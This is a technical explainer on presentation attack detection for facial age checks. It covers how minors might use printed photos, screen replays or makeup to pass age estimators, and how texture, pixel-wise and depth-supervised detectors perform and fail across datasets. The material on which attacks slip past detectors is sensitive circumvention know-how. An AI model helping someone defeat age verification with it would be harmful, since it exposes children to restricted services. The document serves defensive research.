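# Presentation attack detection for facial age verification: printed photos, replays, 3D masks and deepfakes

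## How a facial age check works and what counts as an attack on it

Facial age verification uses a camera image to decide whether a person is old enough, or young enough, for a service. Software estimates the person's age from their face and compares the estimate with a threshold such as 13, 16 or 18. Much of the method's appeal to websites and apps that must now by law keep minors away from some of their content is that it needs no identity document. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counted more than 69 million completed age checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). These included credit card checks and photographs of identity documents, but more of the services offered facial age estimation than any other method.

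In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera something meant to cause a wrong decision, such as a printed photograph, a screen playing a video, a mask, or perhaps a face made up to look older. Presentation attack detection (PAD) automatically sorts what the camera records into genuine presentations and attacks. It is often called liveness detection, though strictly that name fits only methods that test for a living person at the camera. Engineers developed most of PAD for face recognition, which checks who someone is. An age check is concerned with how old they are, which changes what an attacker needs and what counts as an attack.

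### The path of one selfie

Suppose a site for people aged 18 and over asks a visitor for a selfie. The phone's camera records a still image or a short video, and a face detector finds the face and crops the picture around it. PAD then classifies the presentation as bona fide, meaning that a person is showing their own face as the system intends, or as an attack. If PAD finds no attack, an age estimator estimates the person's age in years from the cropped face, and a fixed rule converts that estimate into a decision. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, lists these stages in the same order and calls the last one the policy layer.

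The age estimate takes a fraction of a second. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested six commercial prototypes for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on about eleven million photographs from government files, and measured median running times between 27 and 268 milliseconds per image. The method does not require the service to keep the picture afterwards.

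An age estimator cannot also do the work of PAD. The six prototypes processed almost all of the photographs, and Hanaoka and colleagues remark that deep neural networks operate on any array of pixels "regardless of their semantic content". A photograph of a photograph is also an array of pixels, so without PAD the estimator returns an age for whoever is in the picture, and the rule at the end of the check treats that age as the visitor's.

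A visitor whose estimated age is high enough gets in. One whose estimate is too low is either refused or offered a fallback, such as a scan of an identity document, a credit card check or a digital identity wallet. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Age assurance systems* (2025), the international standard for age checks, calls this kind of sequence "successive validation". It also reserves "verification" for methods that start from a recorded date of birth and classes face analysis as "estimation", a distinction everyday usage mostly ignores.

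Across the services Ofcom examined, an average of 57.8% of people who completed a check, by any method, were classed as adults or as above the higher age the service required. The remainder is hard to interpret because it includes both minors and adults whose estimates fell short, and Ofcom could not tell how many of them later passed a second check.

### How an estimator arrives at an age

Early age estimators relied on hand-picked features such as wrinkle density, skin texture and face geometry, according to *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025). Current ones are neural networks. Developers train them on photographs of people of known age, and the networks learn which pixel patterns go with which ages. *Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent design. A large image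 encoder, with 87 million parameters and pretrained on pairs of images and text, divides the face into small squares and condenses them into a list of numbers. A much smaller network then converts the list into an age.

With regression, that smaller network outputs the age directly. With classification, it outputs a probability for each of a series of ages. The estimate is then the expected value, calculated by multiplying each age by its probability and adding the results. If the network gives a face a probability of 0.2 for age 17, 0.5 for 18 and 0.3 for 19, the estimate is 0.2 × 17 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.3 × 19 = 18.1 years.

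A developer can also train a network to answer only whether a person is over a given age. Hanaoka and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from yes-or-no functions, but according to PPC Land, five of the six developers had built theirs by calling their own age estimator. The finding is therefore limited evidence about networks trained specifically to answer the yes-or-no question.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in years between estimated and true age. For N photographs, with a for the true age and â for the estimate:

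MAE = (1/N) × Σ |â − a|

For people aged 18 to 24, the NIST team measured MAEs between 2.3 and 5.1 years, depending on the algorithm and the source of the photographs. Four of the six algorithms were least accurate on border-crossing photographs, which officers take in a hurry with inexpensive webcams. Selfies taken in dim light may well be no better. Estimates for the same face also vary from moment to moment. In a 60-second video of one of the researchers, they changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

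### Age false positives and the buffer

MAE is a poor guide to how many minors get through. Suppose ten 17-year-olds try to use a service that requires an estimated age of at least 25. An estimator that puts all ten at 20 lets none of them in. One that gets seven exactly right and puts the other three at 27 lets in three, yet both estimators have an MAE of 3 years. A service therefore needs to know how often large overestimates occur. An age false positive is an under-age person whom the system judges old enough, and the false positive rate is the share of under-age people for whom this happens.

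If a service compared estimates with the legal age itself, it would admit every 17-year-old whose estimate was a year too high. To avoid this, services can require the estimate to exceed the legal age by a margin, called a buffer. For a legal age of 18, they commonly require an estimate of at least 25, a buffer of seven years. NIST calls this higher threshold the challenge age. The service sends anyone with a lower estimate, including adults, to the fallback.

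Even with a challenge age of 25, the six algorithms passed between 0.8% and 20% of 14-year-olds and between 4.7% and 35% of 17-year-olds, using fairly good photographs from immigration offices. The rates also differed widely between groups. One algorithm passed 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. Developers have since submitted newer versions, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in a later round was 1.7% at the same challenge age.

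A larger buffer stops more minors but also inconveniences more adults. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the share of each group affected, and the results for one of the six algorithms follow.

| Estimate required | Minors who pass | Adults sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 28 | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

The column for minors is a weighted average over ages 13 to 17. The weights are based on a guess that 60% of 17-year-olds but only about 1% of 13-year-olds would try to get past the check. The NIST team calls this model ad hoc, and a different guess would change the figures. More importantly, every number in the table comes from people who showed the camera their own faces. The evaluation did not measure disguises or other attacks, so it doesn't show how many minors would pass by using them.

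### Bona fide presentations and attacks

The vocabulary of attacks comes from ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system", and a bona fide presentation as one without that goal. The attack instrument is the object or bodily characteristic that the attacker uses. It can be an artefact, such as a print or a mask, and a note to the definition also includes altered parts of the body, such as altered fingerprints.

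These definitions depend on what a person is trying to do, which a camera cannot record. ISO/IEC 30107-1 states in another note that PAD "cannot infer the biometric capture subject's intent". PAD can detect physical evidence that usually accompanies an attack, such as the flatness of paper or the glow of a screen. According to a further note, systems may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely departs from the instructions. An honest adult who turns away from the camera or sits in bad light can therefore look like an attacker.

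Presentation attack detection (PAD) can make two kinds of error, each with its own rate. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that PAD accepts as bona fide. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that PAD rejects as attacks.

"False positive" means different things in presentation attack detection (PAD) and age estimation. In ISO/IEC 30107-1, it is a bona fide presentation that PAD classifies as an attack, which can lock out an adult. In age estimation, it is a minor whom the system classifies as an adult and may therefore let in.

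The standard covers only attacks made at the capture device, in front of a properly working sensor. It does not cover injection attacks, which replace the camera's data inside the device or on the way to the server, although the same fake video can be used in either a presentation attack or an injection attack.

The standard was also written for recognition, so it fits age checks imperfectly. It divides attackers into impostors, who want the system to recognise them as someone else, and concealers, who want to avoid being recognised as anyone it knows. A minor who holds up a picture of an adult is neither, because the system has no list of known people and the minor does not care who the adult is. The definition of an attack still covers this case, since it mentions impersonation and evasion only as examples of an attacker's goals. ISO/IEC 27566-1, the age assurance standard, adopts the term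 almost unchanged and treats a detected attack as a reason to doubt the age result.

### Attacks in both directions

Most public discussion concerns minors who want an estimate at or above the threshold. An adult may also want an estimate below it, to enter a space meant for children. Hanaoka and colleagues cite a chat room for teenagers as a service that needs to confirm its users are young, and Korshunov, George and colleagues, in *Vulnerability of Face Age Verification to Replay Attacks*, mention adult predators who pose as children in video games. The age assurance standard accordingly allows results of the form "under a certain age" and "within an age range" as well as "over".

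If the aim is instead to keep adults out of a space for under-18s, the buffer has to lie below 18. A service might admit people without further checks only if their estimated age is 15 or less, which would inconvenience older teenagers. The harmful error is judging an adult to be young enough to enter. A space for people aged 13 to 15 has both a lower and an upper age limit, with little room for a buffer at either. PPC Land cites Ofcom's view that far fewer systems can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can distinguish adults from minors.

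Five of the six algorithms in the NIST test overestimated age on average, by between 0.9 and 2.6 years, on a set of 6.2 million visa photographs covering all ages. If they also tend to overestimate age near the threshold, this ordinary estimation error helps a minor who wants to seem older and hinders an adult who wants to seem younger.

Presentation attack detection (PAD) may be weakest for children. Korshunov and colleagues point out that the image datasets developers use to train PAD for face recognition contain almost no children. A detector trained on them has had little chance to learn how a real child's face differs from a picture of one, so it could accept the picture or reject the child.

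### Why an age check is easier to attack than face recognition

Face recognition software compares an image of the person at the camera with one from a passport, a phone or a database to check whether both show the same person. An attacker has to get past PAD and also match the stored image, which requires a picture or a mask of that particular person.

An age estimator works from one image and has nothing to compare it with, so any face in the right age range will do, provided the attack gets past PAD. Korshunov and colleagues point out that a photograph of a stranger is therefore as useful as one of an acquaintance. They add that image processing which would ruin an attack on face recognition does not spoil one on age estimation. A filter that ages a face, or a restoration program that sharpens a blurred one by inventing detail, may leave the person unrecognisable, but the result still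 has an apparent age. To demonstrate this, they ran every photograph through such a restoration program before replaying it to the age estimators.

According to Hanaoka and colleagues at NIST, face recognition algorithms have become highly insensitive to expression, lighting and pose because they rely on features that stay fixed in a person. Age changes, so an age estimator has to respond to signs of change, and the NIST team doubts that estimators can ever become as insensitive to passing variations in appearance. An alteration to a live face that leaves the person perfectly recognisable may therefore still shift the estimated age.

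An attacker faces much of the extra difficulty again if the check moves on to a document. Under ISO/IEC 27566-1, a system that relies on an identity document has to ensure that the document is genuine and belongs to the right individual. If it does so by matching a selfie to the document's photograph, a stranger's face is no longer enough. Attackers therefore have good reason to want the age estimate to succeed at the first attempt, and a service that asks for a document only when the estimate is doubtful will never apply the stronger check to a convincing picture of a 40-year-old.

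The ease of an attack also matters legally. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* tells services that publish pornography to counter circumvention methods that are easily accessible to children and that children can reasonably be expected to use. Holding a picture up to a camera clearly meets that description. But Ofcom reported in 2026 that some services had not followed important steps in its guidance, including liveness detection and the use of a challenge age.

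### Three 15-year-olds at the same check

Consider again the site for people aged 18 and over, and three 15-year-olds who try to enter it.

One of them looks 19, and when she shows her own face and follows the instructions, the system estimates her age as 19. There is no attack for PAD to detect, so a verdict of "bona fide" is correct. If the site admits anyone with an estimate of 18 or more, she gets in. This is an age false positive, which is an accuracy error. The right remedy is a buffer, because requiring an estimate of at least 25 would send her to the fallback. A buffer would not stop everyone her age. In the NIST test, between 1.2% and 23% of 15-year-olds received estimates of 25 or more, depending on the algorithm.

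Another visitor holds a photograph of a 35-year-old up to the camera. This is a presentation attack, and the photograph is the attack instrument. If the estimator returns 35, its error for the face in the picture is zero, so neither a seven-year buffer nor a more accurate estimator would stop the attack. Only presentation attack detection (PAD) can do that, and if it accepts the photograph, the failure counts towards its attack presentation classification error rate (APCER).

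The third puts on makeup and receives an estimate of 26. She is alive and the face is her own, so a liveness test ought to pass her. Whether this is an attack is disputed, because the definition depends on why she put the makeup on, and she might have worn the same makeup to school that morning. Hanaoka and colleagues list cosmetics both as an ordinary variation that an estimator should tolerate and as a presentation attack. If a tester labels her makeup an attack, her admission counts as a failure of PAD, but if the tester labels it a bona fide presentation, it counts as an error of the age estimator.

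## Printed photographs and screen replays, and how they are detected from the image

When someone holds a printed photograph or a screen up to an age check, the camera takes a picture of a picture, which engineers call recapture. The face is real and has a real age, so it doesn't reveal the attack. Detectors look instead for changes that the paper or screen and the first camera made to the image. In 2024, Korshunov and colleagues used replayed age-check images to test two detectors that need only one ordinary camera, and both did very badly. Newer detectors do much better, though almost all the evidence for that comes from face recognition.

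### Traces of recapture

Printers mix colours from small dots of a few inks, and a camera close enough to the paper records the dots as a regular grain. Screens form colours with a grid of pixels. A camera sensor is also a grid, and when it photographs another grid of nearly the same fineness, the image shows broad bands, called moiré, that are in neither grid. If 100 screen pixels fall across 104 sensor pixels, 104 − 100 = 4 bands appear over that stretch. The number changes with distance and angle, so moiré can be strong in one frame and absent from the next.

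Recapture also loses information because the face passes through a lens, a sensor and usually image compression twice. Pores, fine hairs and small wrinkles blur first. Ink and displays reproduce a narrower range of colour and brightness than a real scene, so shadows can turn grey and skin can take on a tint. Glossy paper and glass reflect lamps as highlights that do not follow the curves of the face. *Learning Deep Models for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Jourabloo and Liu, 2018) lists lost skin detail, distorted colour, moiré, deformed shape and reflections among the patterns that distinguish recaptured images from live ones.

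Other traces come from the object that carries the picture, such as the edges of the paper or phone and sometimes the fingers holding it. The object is also flat, so every point on a photograph held square to the camera is about equally far away, whereas a live person's nose is nearer than their ears. When the camera moves, the parts of a live face shift relative to one another, unlike those of a flat picture.

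None of these traces is reliable on its own. At selfie distance the dots of a good print may be too small to record, and a crop around the face cuts off the borders. Genuine selfies can have similar defects because cheap front cameras blur skin and glasses reflect lamps. A detector therefore has to combine many weak signs, most of which depend on the camera, printer or screen.

### Why an age estimator ignores them

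Developers train an age estimator to predict a person's age and correct it only for errors in age. Moiré does not change the age of the person in the photograph, so a network whose estimates changed with the moiré would do worse in training. Training therefore pushes the network towards the same estimate for a clean image and a poor one. Developers want this because honest visitors also send blurred and badly lit selfies.

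Many traces of copying disappear before the age estimator runs. Cropping removes borders and fingers, and shrinking the crop averages out print dots. Larger signs of age, such as the proportions of the face, the hairline and deep folds, survive the copying and shrinking. Fine wrinkles may be lost, so a recaptured face might look slightly younger, if it changes at all.

Shrinking an image also removes some of the evidence that PAD could use. Several of the detectors described below work on crops of only 224 by 224 pixels, so they can use only traces coarse enough to remain at that size.

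### Texture features designed by hand

Early detectors measured texture with formulas that engineers had written themselves. The best known of these, local binary patterns (LBP), compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. A neighbour that is at least as bright as the centre counts as 1 and a darker one as 0. Take this patch of brightness values:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 98 | 101 |
| 97 | 100 | 103 |
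| 102 | 96 | 99 |

Reading the neighbours clockwise from the top left gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, which is 178 in binary. If stronger light added 20 to every value, the code would still be 178. The software counts how often each code occurs in the face, and a simple classifier learns which counts are typical of skin and which of paper or screens. A related method, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side.

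Such features take little computation and work from a single image. According to Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, the major drawback of these features is that they need high-resolution images to pick up fine detail, and they work poorly in bad light. A teenager's selfie taken in a dark bedroom may lack both the resolution and the light they need.

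With several frames, software can also compare the movement of the face and the background. A picture that includes some of its own background moves as one piece, whereas a live head usually moves independently of the wall behind it. A replayed video can contain blinking and mouth movements, so simple checks for these movements stop still photographs better than videos.

### Pixel-wise supervision

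Neural networks made hand-written formulas unnecessary because they can learn useful patterns from labelled examples. But Liu and colleagues warn that a network trained only to answer "live" or "attack" can rely on any cue that happens to separate its training images, such as the frame of a screen. It then fails when the frame is out of view.

George and Marcel (2019), in *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, tried to prevent this by training a detector to classify every part of the face. Their detector, DeepPixBiS, converts a crop of 224 by 224 pixels into a map of 14 by 14 cells, each holding the probability that its part of the image is bona fide. During training, the correct map is all ones for a bona fide face and all zeros for an attack. A final layer combines the cells into a single probability for the whole image.

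The training loss, the number that training tries to make small, has a part for the map and a part for the single answer. Both use binary cross-entropy. With y for the correct label (1 for bona fide, 0 for attack) and p for the network's probability, the loss of one cell or of the single answer is

loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

The network averages this over the 196 cells to get the pixel-wise part and then combines the two parts:

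L = λ × L(pixel-wise) + (1 − λ) × L(binary), with λ = 0.5

Suppose the network is given a photograph on a screen and detects the screen's frame along one side. Half of its cells give a probability of 0.1 that the face is bona fide, the other half give 0.9, and the single answer is 0.2. The single answer is nearly right, so its loss is only 0.22. The wrong cells have a loss of 2.30 each and the right ones 0.11, an average of 1.20. The total loss is 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.71, and most of it comes from the half of the face where the network detected no sign of the screen. Training therefore continues to push the network towards cues that occur all over the picture. In use, the detector takes the mean of the map as its score and does not use the single answer.

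Giving every cell the same label makes sense when a sheet of paper or a screen fills the crop. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (2021) points out that this is less suitable when an attack covers only part of the face, because some cells then carry the wrong label.

 It deals with faces behind medical masks, where an attacker's picture and real cloth can share one image.

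The usual measure of a detector's accuracy is the average of its two error rates, APCER and BPCER, which would be 50% for random guessing. George and Marcel tested DeepPixBiS on two collections of phone videos, OULU-NPU (55 people) and Replay-Mobile (40 people), both of which include printed and replayed faces. They also tested two detectors with hand-designed features, one using LBP and the other using 139 measures of image quality.

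| Trained on | Tested on | Average error, DeepPixBiS | Average error, LBP | Average error, image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULU-NPU | OULU-NPU | 0.4% | 32.2% | 24.6% |
| OULU-NPU | Replay-Mobile | 12.4% | 35.0% | 31.6% |
| Replay-Mobile | Replay-Mobile | 0.0% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Replay-Mobile | OULU-NPU | 22.7% | 43.6% | 42.3% |

DeepPixBiS was nearly perfect on new videos from the collection it had trained on, and much worse on the other collection. This drop is due to domain shift: each collection has its own cameras, rooms, printers and screens, and a network learns some of their peculiarities along with the general signs of recapture. George and Marcel also found that the detector usually missed more prints than replays on OULU-NPU, which they attribute to the high quality of the prints.

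### Central difference convolution

Most image networks are built from convolutions. A convolution moves a small window, often three pixels by three, across the image, multiplies each value in the window by a learned weight and adds the results. The sum depends heavily on how bright the window is overall, while the traces of recapture are small differences between neighbouring pixels. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Searching Central Difference Convolutional Networks for Face Anti-Spoofing*, therefore borrowed the idea behind LBP and subtracted the central value first:

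y(p₀) = θ × Σ w(pₙ) × [x(p₀ + pₙ) − x(p₀)] + (1 − θ) × Σ w(pₙ) × x(p₀ + pₙ)

Here x is the input, p₀ the centre of the window, pₙ the step from the centre to each of the nine positions, and w the weights. The first sum is the difference term and the second is an ordinary convolution. The setting θ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each contributes.

Take a window in which all nine values are 100. Every difference is 100 − 100 = 0, so the difference term is zero whatever the weights are. Now let one neighbour be 80, as if a dot of ink had darkened it. With all nine weights set to 1 for simplicity and θ = 0.7, the results are:

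| Window | Difference term | Ordinary term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 100 | 0 | 900 | 270 |
| One neighbour darker by 20 | −20 | 880 | 250 |
| Uniform, 150 | 0 | 1,350 | 405 |
| One neighbour darker by 20, the rest 150 | −20 | 1,330 | 385 |

The extra brightness changes the ordinary term by 450 and the dot changes it by only 20. The difference term responds to the dot alone, by the same amount in both lights. (Real lighting often multiplies brightness instead of adding to it, in which case the difference would grow as well.)

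Yu and colleagues kept some of the ordinary term because a detector also needs information about which part of the face it is processing. On the OULU-NPU test in which the lighting and location change between training and testing, a network with ordinary convolutions had an average error of 3.8%. Their network with θ = 0.7, called CDCN, had an error of 1.0%. For a second version, CDCN++, they used software to search for a better arrangement of layers and added a module that gives more weight to the most informative regions of the image. The search alone reduced the error to 0.7%, and adding the module reduced it to 0.2%.

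The gain only partly carried over to other collections. When CDCN++ was trained on CASIA-MFSD and tested on Replay-Attack, both older collections, its average error was 6.5%, against 17.5% for the best earlier method in the paper's comparison. With the two collections swapped, its error was 29.8%, higher than the 24.0% of an earlier method that used several video frames.

### Training a network to predict depth

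CDCN outputs a depth map, a 32 by 32 grid that represents how near each part of the face is to the camera, whereas DeepPixBiS outputs a map of ones and zeros. Atoum and colleagues trained a network to produce depth maps in 2017, and Liu and colleagues added a second training target, based on the pulse, in 2018. For every live face in the training set, Liu and colleagues fitted a three-dimensional face model to the image and scaled the depths so that the nearest point, usually the nose, had the value 1 and the farthest 0. For every print or replay, they set the target to 0 everywhere. CDCN's score for a new image is the mean of the map it predicts, so a face whose predicted map is flat scores as an attack.

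This procedure does not measure distance as a depth sensor would, and Liu and colleagues call the result a "pseudo-depth". A good photograph of a face has the same shading around the nose as the face itself, so the network cannot use shading to detect that the paper is flat. To predict zero depth for the photograph, it has to use other differences, such as blur, colour or grain. The depth map is meant to make the network use such evidence from every part of the face.

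George and Marcel argued that a detector does not need an accurate depth map, and that using a map of ones and zeros spares developers from having to construct a three-dimensional face for every training image. Results on OULU-NPU favour depth, at least in its hardest test, which changes the lighting, the phone and the attack instrument together. DeepPixBiS had an average error of 25.0% in that test, compared with 9.5% for the 2018 depth and pulse network and 5.0% for CDCN++. But these networks differ in much more than their training targets, so the comparison does not show which kind of map works better. *Revisiting Pixel-Wise Supervision for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) covers both kinds and proposes supervising a network at several scales at once, so that it learns from small patches as well as from larger regions.

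### The 2024 replay experiment

Korshunov and colleagues chose two detectors, DeepPixBiS and CDCN++, for their test of age checks. They took 3,504 photographs from UTKFace, a standard collection for age estimation whose subjects range from babies to people over 100. They sharpened the faces with the restoration program mentioned earlier, displayed them on a tablet, and recaptured them with three phones of different makes under controlled lighting. The resulting dataset, UTKPAD, has three recaptured versions of each face, and each person's true age is known.

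The researchers gave the originals and the replays to age estimators trained in four ways, with seven age categories from "childhood" to "seniority":

- Classification treats the categories as separate answers, one of which is correct.
- Regression via classification divides the age range into classes in several overlapping ways and averages the ages that the different divisions suggest.
- Distribution training replaces the single correct age with a bell curve around it, so that a near miss costs less than a large error.
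- Adaptive distribution training also varies the width of the bell curve with the person's age.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score. For each category, precision P is the share of faces placed in it that belong there, and recall R is the share of faces belonging there that the estimator found. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and the reported score averages the categories, weighted by size. A perfect estimator scores 1. These are the results for the most accurate version of each method that used the same small network:

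| Training method | Originals | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive distribution | 0.599 | 0.566 | 0.567 | 0.586 |
| Regression via classification | 0.596 | 0.571 | 0.573 | 0.583 |
| Distribution | 0.589 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.597 |
| Classification | 0.574 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.560 |

Recapture barely affected the estimates. The largest drop in score for any of the eight models tested was 0.057, and two models scored slightly higher on the replays from phone C than on the originals.

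However, F1 does not measure how often attacks succeed. It counts a 40-year-old placed in the over-50 category as an error, although either estimate would admit the visitor to an adult site. The detailed results for an adaptive model are more informative. For faces aged 35 to 50, the model placed 99% of the originals and 95% of the replays from phone C in categories of 25 and over. For faces aged 25 to 35, the share fell from 88% to 78%. The model's age estimates were slightly lower for replays, as the loss of fine wrinkles would suggest, but a seven-year buffer would have stopped few pictures of middle-aged people.

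The estimators were weak. Even on the originals, this model placed 41% of 13- to 18-year-olds in categories of 25 and over. None of the six algorithms in the NIST test passed as large a share of 17-year-olds on good photographs. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to commercial products. The small difference between originals and replays is more likely to apply to those products, because it follows from how developers generally train estimators.

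Korshunov and colleagues trained both detectors on OULU-NPU and set each one's threshold where its two error rates were equal on that collection. Both detectors failed on the age images when used with those thresholds.

| Average error | OULU-NPU | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 2.1% | 38.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| CDCN++ | 7.5% | 45.4% | 52.9% | 61.2% |

Two other thresholds, one more lenient towards attacks and one stricter, did not help. Across all three thresholds, error rates on the age images ranged from 34.8% to 63.3%. The researchers concluded that age verification needs its own attack detectors.

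### Web photographs in place of live faces

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the bona fide images changed along with the attacks. OULU-NPU's are phone videos of people who were actually there, while the age test used the original UTKFace files, many of them small pictures from the web, which are a different kind of image. Strictly speaking, the test contained no bona fide presentations, because nobody was showing their own face to a phone.

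The error rates suggest this problem. A detector that found no useful signs would be wrong about half the time, but CDCN++ had an average error of 61.2%, which means it accepted a larger share of the replays than of the originals. This is probably because the replays were sharpened faces recorded with phones, much like the bona fide videos it had trained on, while the originals had the low resolution and lost detail that it had learned to associate with attacks. Korshunov and colleagues report only the average of the two error rates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

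In an earlier test that allows a rough comparison, DeepPixBiS was trained on the same part of OULU-NPU and had an average error of 12.4% on Replay-Mobile, where the bona fide faces were live. Moving to another collection of phone videos thus raised its error by about 12 percentage points, while moving to the age images raised it by between 37 and 56. Much of the difference probably comes from the web photographs and the sharpening, although the subjects' ages and the newer equipment may also have contributed.

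Changes on the genuine side also cause trouble in practice. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial detectors on selfies of 634 paid volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers counted how many stayed below 3% on every phone:

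| Conditions | Detectors below 3% |
|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 |
| Similar brightness, with an app taking the picture automatically | 4 of 9 |
| Very low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 |

One detector that rejected no one in office light rejected 66% of volunteers in low light on one of the phones. On average, low light multiplied the odds of a wrongful rejection by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. A change in lighting alone can therefore make a detector reject many honest users, which matters for age checks at home, where people choose their own light. The study included no attacks, so it cannot show whether the detector that passed in all conditions is accurate or merely lenient.

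### Making detectors work on unfamiliar datasets

Research on PAD now concentrates on making detectors work across datasets. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes this as the central challenge, because the traces of an attack are fine-grained and specific to the recording conditions.

The standard test uses four collections: OULU-NPU, CASIA-MFSD, Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD. Researchers train a detector on three of them, test it on the fourth, repeat this for each collection and average the four errors. Domain generalisation methods try to make a network rely on what the training collections have in common. One of them, SSDG, pulls bona fide faces from all the training collections together in the network's internal representation but leaves attacks scattered, since a print and a replay need not resemble each other.

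Another approach is to add variety to the training images with software. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) trained with images to which software had added defects. When the software adds camera shake or low resolution, the image keeps its label, so a blurred live face is still labelled live. When it adds moiré or the colour distortion of a print, the label changes to "attack". The network can thus learn to tell a poor photograph from a recaptured one, a distinction that the web photographs of 2024 seem to have disrupted.

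The larger change has been in the networks that developers start from. A foundation model is a network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, which developers then adapt to a particular task. CLIP learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 from pictures alone. Feng and colleagues compared 15 pretrained networks on the standard test and found that a version of DINOv2 separated attacks from live faces best on average, slightly ahead of CLIP. *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes a model pretrained specifically for face security. With only ordinary fine-tuning, it did better on the same four collections than the other foundation models in the paper's comparison.

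Vision-language detectors, such as FLIP (2023), also use the text side of a model like CLIP. They compare an image with verbal descriptions of live and fake faces, which links the decision to general concepts as well as to the look of the training images. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use only CLIP's image encoder in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, the source of the most recent result in the table below. They leave the encoder's original weights unchanged and train about 1.3 million additional ones, of which the finished detector keeps about 300,000. During training, they hide 30% of the image and have the network predict the internal features of the hidden parts from the rest, in addition to classifying the face.

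| Detector | Year | Average error on the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| SSDG | 2020 | 11.29% |
| GAC-FAS, a later domain generalisation method | 2024 | 6.52% |
| DINOv2 detector of Feng and colleagues | 2026 | 7.63% |
| CLIP detector of Yusuf and colleagues | 2026 | 3.74% |
| FLIP, with an additional training collection | 2023 | 3.01% |
| CLIP detector of Yusuf and colleagues, with the same addition | 2026 | 2.35% |

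The additional collection, CelebA-Spoof, is much larger than the others. More varied data evidently helps about as much as a better method. Feng and colleagues also list a detector with an average error of 1.33%. However, it includes a language model and has 3.1 billion parameters, compared with 87 million for their own detector, so it is harder to run on a phone.

These numbers somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold using the test images. Yusuf and colleagues set theirs on separate development images, but used labelled images from the target collection to decide which version of the network to keep. A service would have no such labels for a new phone or a new kind of screen. Korshunov and colleagues did not use the age images to adjust their detectors, so their test was stricter in this respect.

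Harder tests also produce higher errors. When Yusuf and colleagues trained on the four standard collections and tested... 

one at a time, with a single collection for training and the other three for testing, the average error rose to 11.36%. With three of the collections for training and CelebA-Spoof as the target, it was 10.74%: the detector accepted 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of live faces. In a further test they left one type of attack out of training and then presented it. The error was 0.19% for prints but 9.22% for replays. Other networks in the same comparison had errors between 9% and 18% on prints, so it would be wrong to conclude that prints are now the easy case.

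Starting from a foundation model does not guarantee that a detector will work on unfamiliar data either. *MS-MFAD* (2026) reports that a CLIP model had an average error of 0.84% on a deepfake dataset of the kind it had trained on, and about 48% on an unfamiliar one. A specialised model with seven billion parameters still had an error of 35.9% on the unfamiliar set. These tests are not limited to recaptured pictures, but they show the same weakness on unfamiliar data as DeepPixBiS, a far smaller network, did in 2019.

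### The 2025 competition

Competitions are a useful check on detectors because the organisers keep the test images hidden. Entrants to the face anti-spoofing challenge at ICCV 2025, a major computer vision conference, had to build one detector for both physical attacks and digitally altered faces. Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues (2025) reached an average error of 2.10% on the hidden test with the method described in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*.

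Their result provides little evidence about prints and replays. Of the 21,528 attack images in the training set, only 43 were prints and 109 were replays. The team matched each attack with a live image of what appeared to be the same person and discarded attacks without a close match. This removed every print and replay, so the detector was trained only on digital alterations. Its error also depended heavily on the similarity threshold used for matching. On the validation images, the error was 1.1% with a threshold of 0.90, but 7.7% with 0.89 and 5.9% with 0.91.

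### What has changed since 2024

Korshunov and colleagues tested detectors from 2019 and 2020, each trained on a single collection, although FLIP already existed when they published. The closest modern comparison is the detector of Yusuf and colleagues, which had errors of 5.0%, 8.2% and 11.3% on the three other standard collections when trained on OULU-NPU alone. Errors of 40% or 60% therefore no longer fairly represent how well single-camera detection can handle an unfamiliar replay, provided that the genuine images are live faces.

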